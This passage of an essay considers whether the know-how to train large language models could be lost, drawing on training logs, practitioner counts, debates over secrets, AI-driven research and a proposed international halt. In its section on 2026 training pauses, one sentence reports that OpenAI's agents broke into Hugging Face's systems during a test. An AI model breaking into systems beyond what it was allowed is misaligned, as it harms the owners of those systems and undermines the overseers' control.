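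In the worst stretch, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from step 199,500, and most of the attempts that got far enough failed again at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the problem returned later. The run then resumed from the same saved copy more than forty times before going back another 500 steps got it through. The designers had chosen not to limit these repeats, because repeated failure at one step is a signal for an engineer to step in and decide how far to go back.

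Sometimes the right decision is to do nothing. While the team was training one of the smaller models, two of the model's test scores fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, with no jump in the loss, and both had recovered by the next check. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who has led training projects at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, advises teams to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them. Even with that advice, a newcomer may need several runs to learn what counts as overreacting.

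### How much they have written down

The K2-Horizon team released its training data, logs from 58 runs, 380 saved copies of the models and 17 collections of code, so anyone can look up details as specific as how the loss changed at step 199,555.

The team also used calculation instead of judgement to choose a data mixture. They trained small models on several candidate mixtures, fitted curves to the results and predicted how each mixture would do at full size. The mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion weights was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion. Relying on the small test alone would have led to the wrong choice, though the predicted gap between best and worst was only about two points on the average test score.

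Other developers have published their diagnoses, and equipment is taking over some of the work of skilled people, as it did with PCR. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose loss dipped 16 times in each phase of training because the engineers had divided the data into 16 equal parts, and duplicated documents had ended up at about the same place in each. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes instruments built to detect three recurring faults, including one in which parts of the model stop contributing even though the usual measurements look healthy. With these instruments, the team had only one sudden jump in the loss during the run.

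Published reports still leave a lot out. Lewis Tunstall, a co-author of the Hugging Face guide, says in a lecture abstract that most of the decisions that really mattered "never make it into the final paper" (Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*). Logs help, but they record what engineers did more fully than why they did it or what else they considered.

Engineers also can't write down what they don't know. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to stabilise DeepSeek's latest large model, but says that why they work "remains an open question". *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that parts of the model kept failing during early runs. The team was short of time and made six changes at once, so a reader can't easily tell which ones mattered. One of them initially did nothing because a bug had set its strength to zero.

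This resembles the ignorance behind the Fogbank failure, but it is less dangerous while the code survives. Somebody can copy the Arcee code exactly, including the bug. With enough chips, they could also remove the six changes one at a time to see what each one does. The ignorance becomes a problem when a later team rewrites the code for new hardware and leaves out something that looks useless.

Newcomers can train small models such as GPT-2 from the records alone. There is no clear case of newcomers doing this with a large model, because the teams that publish the best accounts had usually trained models before. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year.

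### How many people can do it

Nobody has counted the people who can run a large training project. Hugging Face guesses that two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, though it presumably means people who already know how.

Tülu 3 was an Ai2 project that improved existing models through further training. Lambert says it had more than 20 authors, took about four months and tested around 1,000 versions. He thinks two to four engineers could now apply the same approach, because pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

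At least twenty organisations have trained a substantial language model of their own, including companies in the United States, China and Europe and institutes in the United Arab Emirates. If each has between 20 and 100 people who have made the central decisions in a large training run, the total is between 400 and 2,000 people. The figures per organisation are guesses, and the lower one is based on Tülu 3. Fewer people have made such decisions at the frontier, where perhaps half a dozen companies train the largest models.

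Particular techniques have far fewer practitioners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his essay series Situational Awareness that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets in 2024. But he thought only dozens at any one company needed to know the key details of a given breakthrough. The United States had about as many good nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s.

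Know-how held by a few dozen people at one company could be lost if the company closed. But AI researchers change employers often and take what they know with them, so a technique rarely stays at one company for long. The twenty organisations are also spread over several continents, so no single earthquake or bankruptcy could remove them all, though an industry-wide slump or an international ban could affect most of them at once.

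### The dispute over secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), considers how companies could protect their methods from theft. They point out that a company can lock up a file of weights, but its methods are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. One training recipe may exist in all of these.

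A method is easier to steal but harder to lose when it is held in documents, in code and by staff. If a fire destroys the documents, the code and the staff remain. But the main principle of the report's security levels is compartmentalisation, which lets fewer people see the whole method. That would also make methods easier to lose, as with Greek fire.

Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets are decisive, and argued that having them could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. Buck and Anders think few of them are important, and that new methods have been the least important kind of inside information, at least for people working on safety. They do list some secrets that mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data before Google DeepMind published the rule, and OpenAI was at first secretive about training models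 to reason. Both methods are now public.

These views are easier to compare in units of time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about two years and three months of progress, and a hundredfold advantage nearly four and a half years. Buck's estimate for inside information was two and a half months, though his question was narrower.

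Aschenbrenner also predicted that leading companies would pull far ahead of open models within a couple of years, because they had stopped publishing their advances. Two years later, the best open models were still only four to eight months behind. This is evidence against his prediction, but it isn't conclusive. He had said the gap would open only if the companies stopped their secrets from leaking, and he thought their security was terrible. Distillation may also make the open developers' methods look better than they are.

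Both sides are mostly arguing about ideas that one person can explain to another. Aschenbrenner thought an informed employee could relay many of the key secrets in a short conversation. Taste, as researchers call the sense of which problems and experiments are worth trying, is harder to pass on. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Karpathy's description of students learning it by watching an adviser's eyes roll or light up at their ideas. A spy cannot photograph taste, and the report suggests that a rival would have to recruit the people who have it, which is also how British laboratories got some of their know-how for the TEA laser.

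### Rich companies that struggled and newcomers that caught up

Ideas, money and chips were not enough to put Google in the lead from the start. Its researchers invented the transformer, it designs its own AI chips and it could outspend almost anyone. But Interconnects describes it as the slowest of the leading companies to get its training organisation right, after reorganisations and muddled launches such as that of the chatbot Bard. Lambert thought Meta was still looking for the right approach despite its talent and resources. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, and the company then made very large pay offers to researchers at its rivals. The resulting team's first model was Muse Spark.

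Lambert's explanation is that a large company can do plenty of good research and still fail to combine it, because different groups fight to get their own work into the model and managers insist on decisions that the experiments don't support. He bases this partly on private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. Bad management and missing skill are also hard to tell apart, as they were in the argument over Fogbank. Google's models later joined the leaders, so its weakness only delayed the company.

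DeepSeek shows that a capable new team could acquire the skill to build competitive models within about two years, at a time when other companies were publishing methods and selling access to strong models. It was founded in 2023, and by early 2025 its models competed with leading American ones on several tests. Its success doesn't show that the skill is cheap to acquire. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

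In its developers' own tests, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most of the coding and agent tasks against four recent open models, but it was weaker on expert-level science. The university team had trained a large model before, and it borrowed the dimensions of three smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series.

These cases favour Buck and Anders's view on the loss of know-how. The ability to combine known ideas into one good model seems scarcer than the ideas themselves, but people have learned it repeatedly, usually within a few years.

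### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do some of this work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and the second is based on ratings by its own models. Writing code is only part of running a training project.

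In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that by mid-2026 AI systems could do the engineering more reliably than they could judge whether the research was good.

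If a model could run a whole training project well, a company could make as many copies of the model as it liked, and would not lose that skill to retirement.

A thousand copies of one AI model would not preserve know-how as well as a thousand people, though. In Henrich's model, a large population has an advantage because its learners differ, whereas copies share the same blind spots and are likely to make the same mistakes. Copies also need working chips, so a chip shortage severe enough to stop training might leave little capacity to run the models that contain the training know-how.

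Meanwhile, fewer people might practise these skills. An engineer who has spent years tracing the causes of odd dips in the loss has probably learned which ones to ignore. If AI systems do the tracing, new engineers will get less of that experience, and eventually nobody may be able to tell when the AI is wrong. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a theoretical model of a related problem by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In their model, people who learn something for themselves also add to what everyone knows. Good advice from AI gives them less reason to learn, and if shared knowledge falls below a critical level, learning and knowledge decline together.

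The model concerns society's general knowledge and has not been tested on the staff of AI companies. In the model, the decline is less likely in a well-connected community, or where people have to keep learning, as in professions with compulsory training. AI companies could similarly require engineers to run some projects without AI help, much as Ise's carpenters rebuild a shrine that has not worn out. But the companies would have to pay for the extra time, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to do so.

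### Demand and short pauses

For now, strong demand for AI keeps the people who build it in practice. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with sales above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

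In the same survey, however, the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had not risen from 37%. If many customers decided that AI was not worth the price, developers would probably cut the training of new models before they stopped selling access to existing ones. Some engineers would stay in related jobs, running and adapting the existing models, and others would move to ordinary software work. A company such as Google could pay for training with money from its other businesses, and governments might support it for military reasons. A slump could therefore move many practitioners out of model training while others continued the work.

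Several companies paused training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and in August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

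Pauses this short do little damage to skill. At the rate Benkard estimated for aircraft production, a company would lose about 2% of its accumulated experience in a two-week stop. AI engineers who keep their jobs can also study old logs or work on smaller models during the pause. Restarting takes time for other reasons. Lambert thinks Tülu 3 would have taken about a month less if the same team had been working on such projects continuously all year.

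### What a long halt would do

In 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an international agreement for a much longer halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to enforce. People could keep using current AI applications. The halt would last until development could continue safely, so any loss of skill would be a side effect.

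The draft limits a training run to 10²⁴ calculations and provides for monitoring of runs somewhat below that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active weight per token. By that rule, SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ calculations and would have been allowed. The largest K2-Horizon model, which uses about 23 billion of its weights for each token, took about 2 × 10²⁴, which exceeds the limit. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 66 times the limit.

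Engineers could therefore keep practising on modest-sized models, as far as the ban on research allowed. They would still mix data, watch the loss and track down bugs, but they would get no practice with problems that appear only in very large runs. They also could not check whether their small experiments still predicted the results of large ones. American weapons laboratories have been in a similar position since explosive testing stopped.

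A stricter ban could end the work altogether. If there are 2,000 practitioners, 10% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them, then 2,000 × 0.9^t are left after t years. The table uses these assumptions and two more: the work divides into 100 specialities with 20 people in each, and people leave independently of one another.

| Years without recruits | Practitioners left | Average left in each speciality | Chance that a given speciality has nobody left |
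|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 697 | 7 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 243 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 30 | 85 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 40 | 30 | 0.3 | 74% |

The fall from 2,000 people to about 240 in twenty years would not by itself mean that the know-how was lost. Far fewer than 240 people worked on Tülu 3. Most of those who left would also still be alive, since an engineer who was 30 at the start would be 50, and a determined government could hire some of them back. A head count also doesn't show whether a new team could manage with the surviving records, which in this case would include working code, logs, and probably AI models able to explain them.

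The last column is more worrying, because after twenty years about seven of the 100 specialities would have nobody left, even though the total still looked healthy. People from neighbouring specialities could probably fill some of the gaps. Others might go unnoticed until a large run failed in a way that only the missing people would have recognised.

Forty years is closer to the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. By then, about three-quarters of the specialities would have no one left, and many of the original engineers would be retired or dead. A new team would have to rely on records such as the K2-Horizon logs and any old models that still ran. It could practise on small models within days, but it would have to try building a large one to find out whether the records were good enough.
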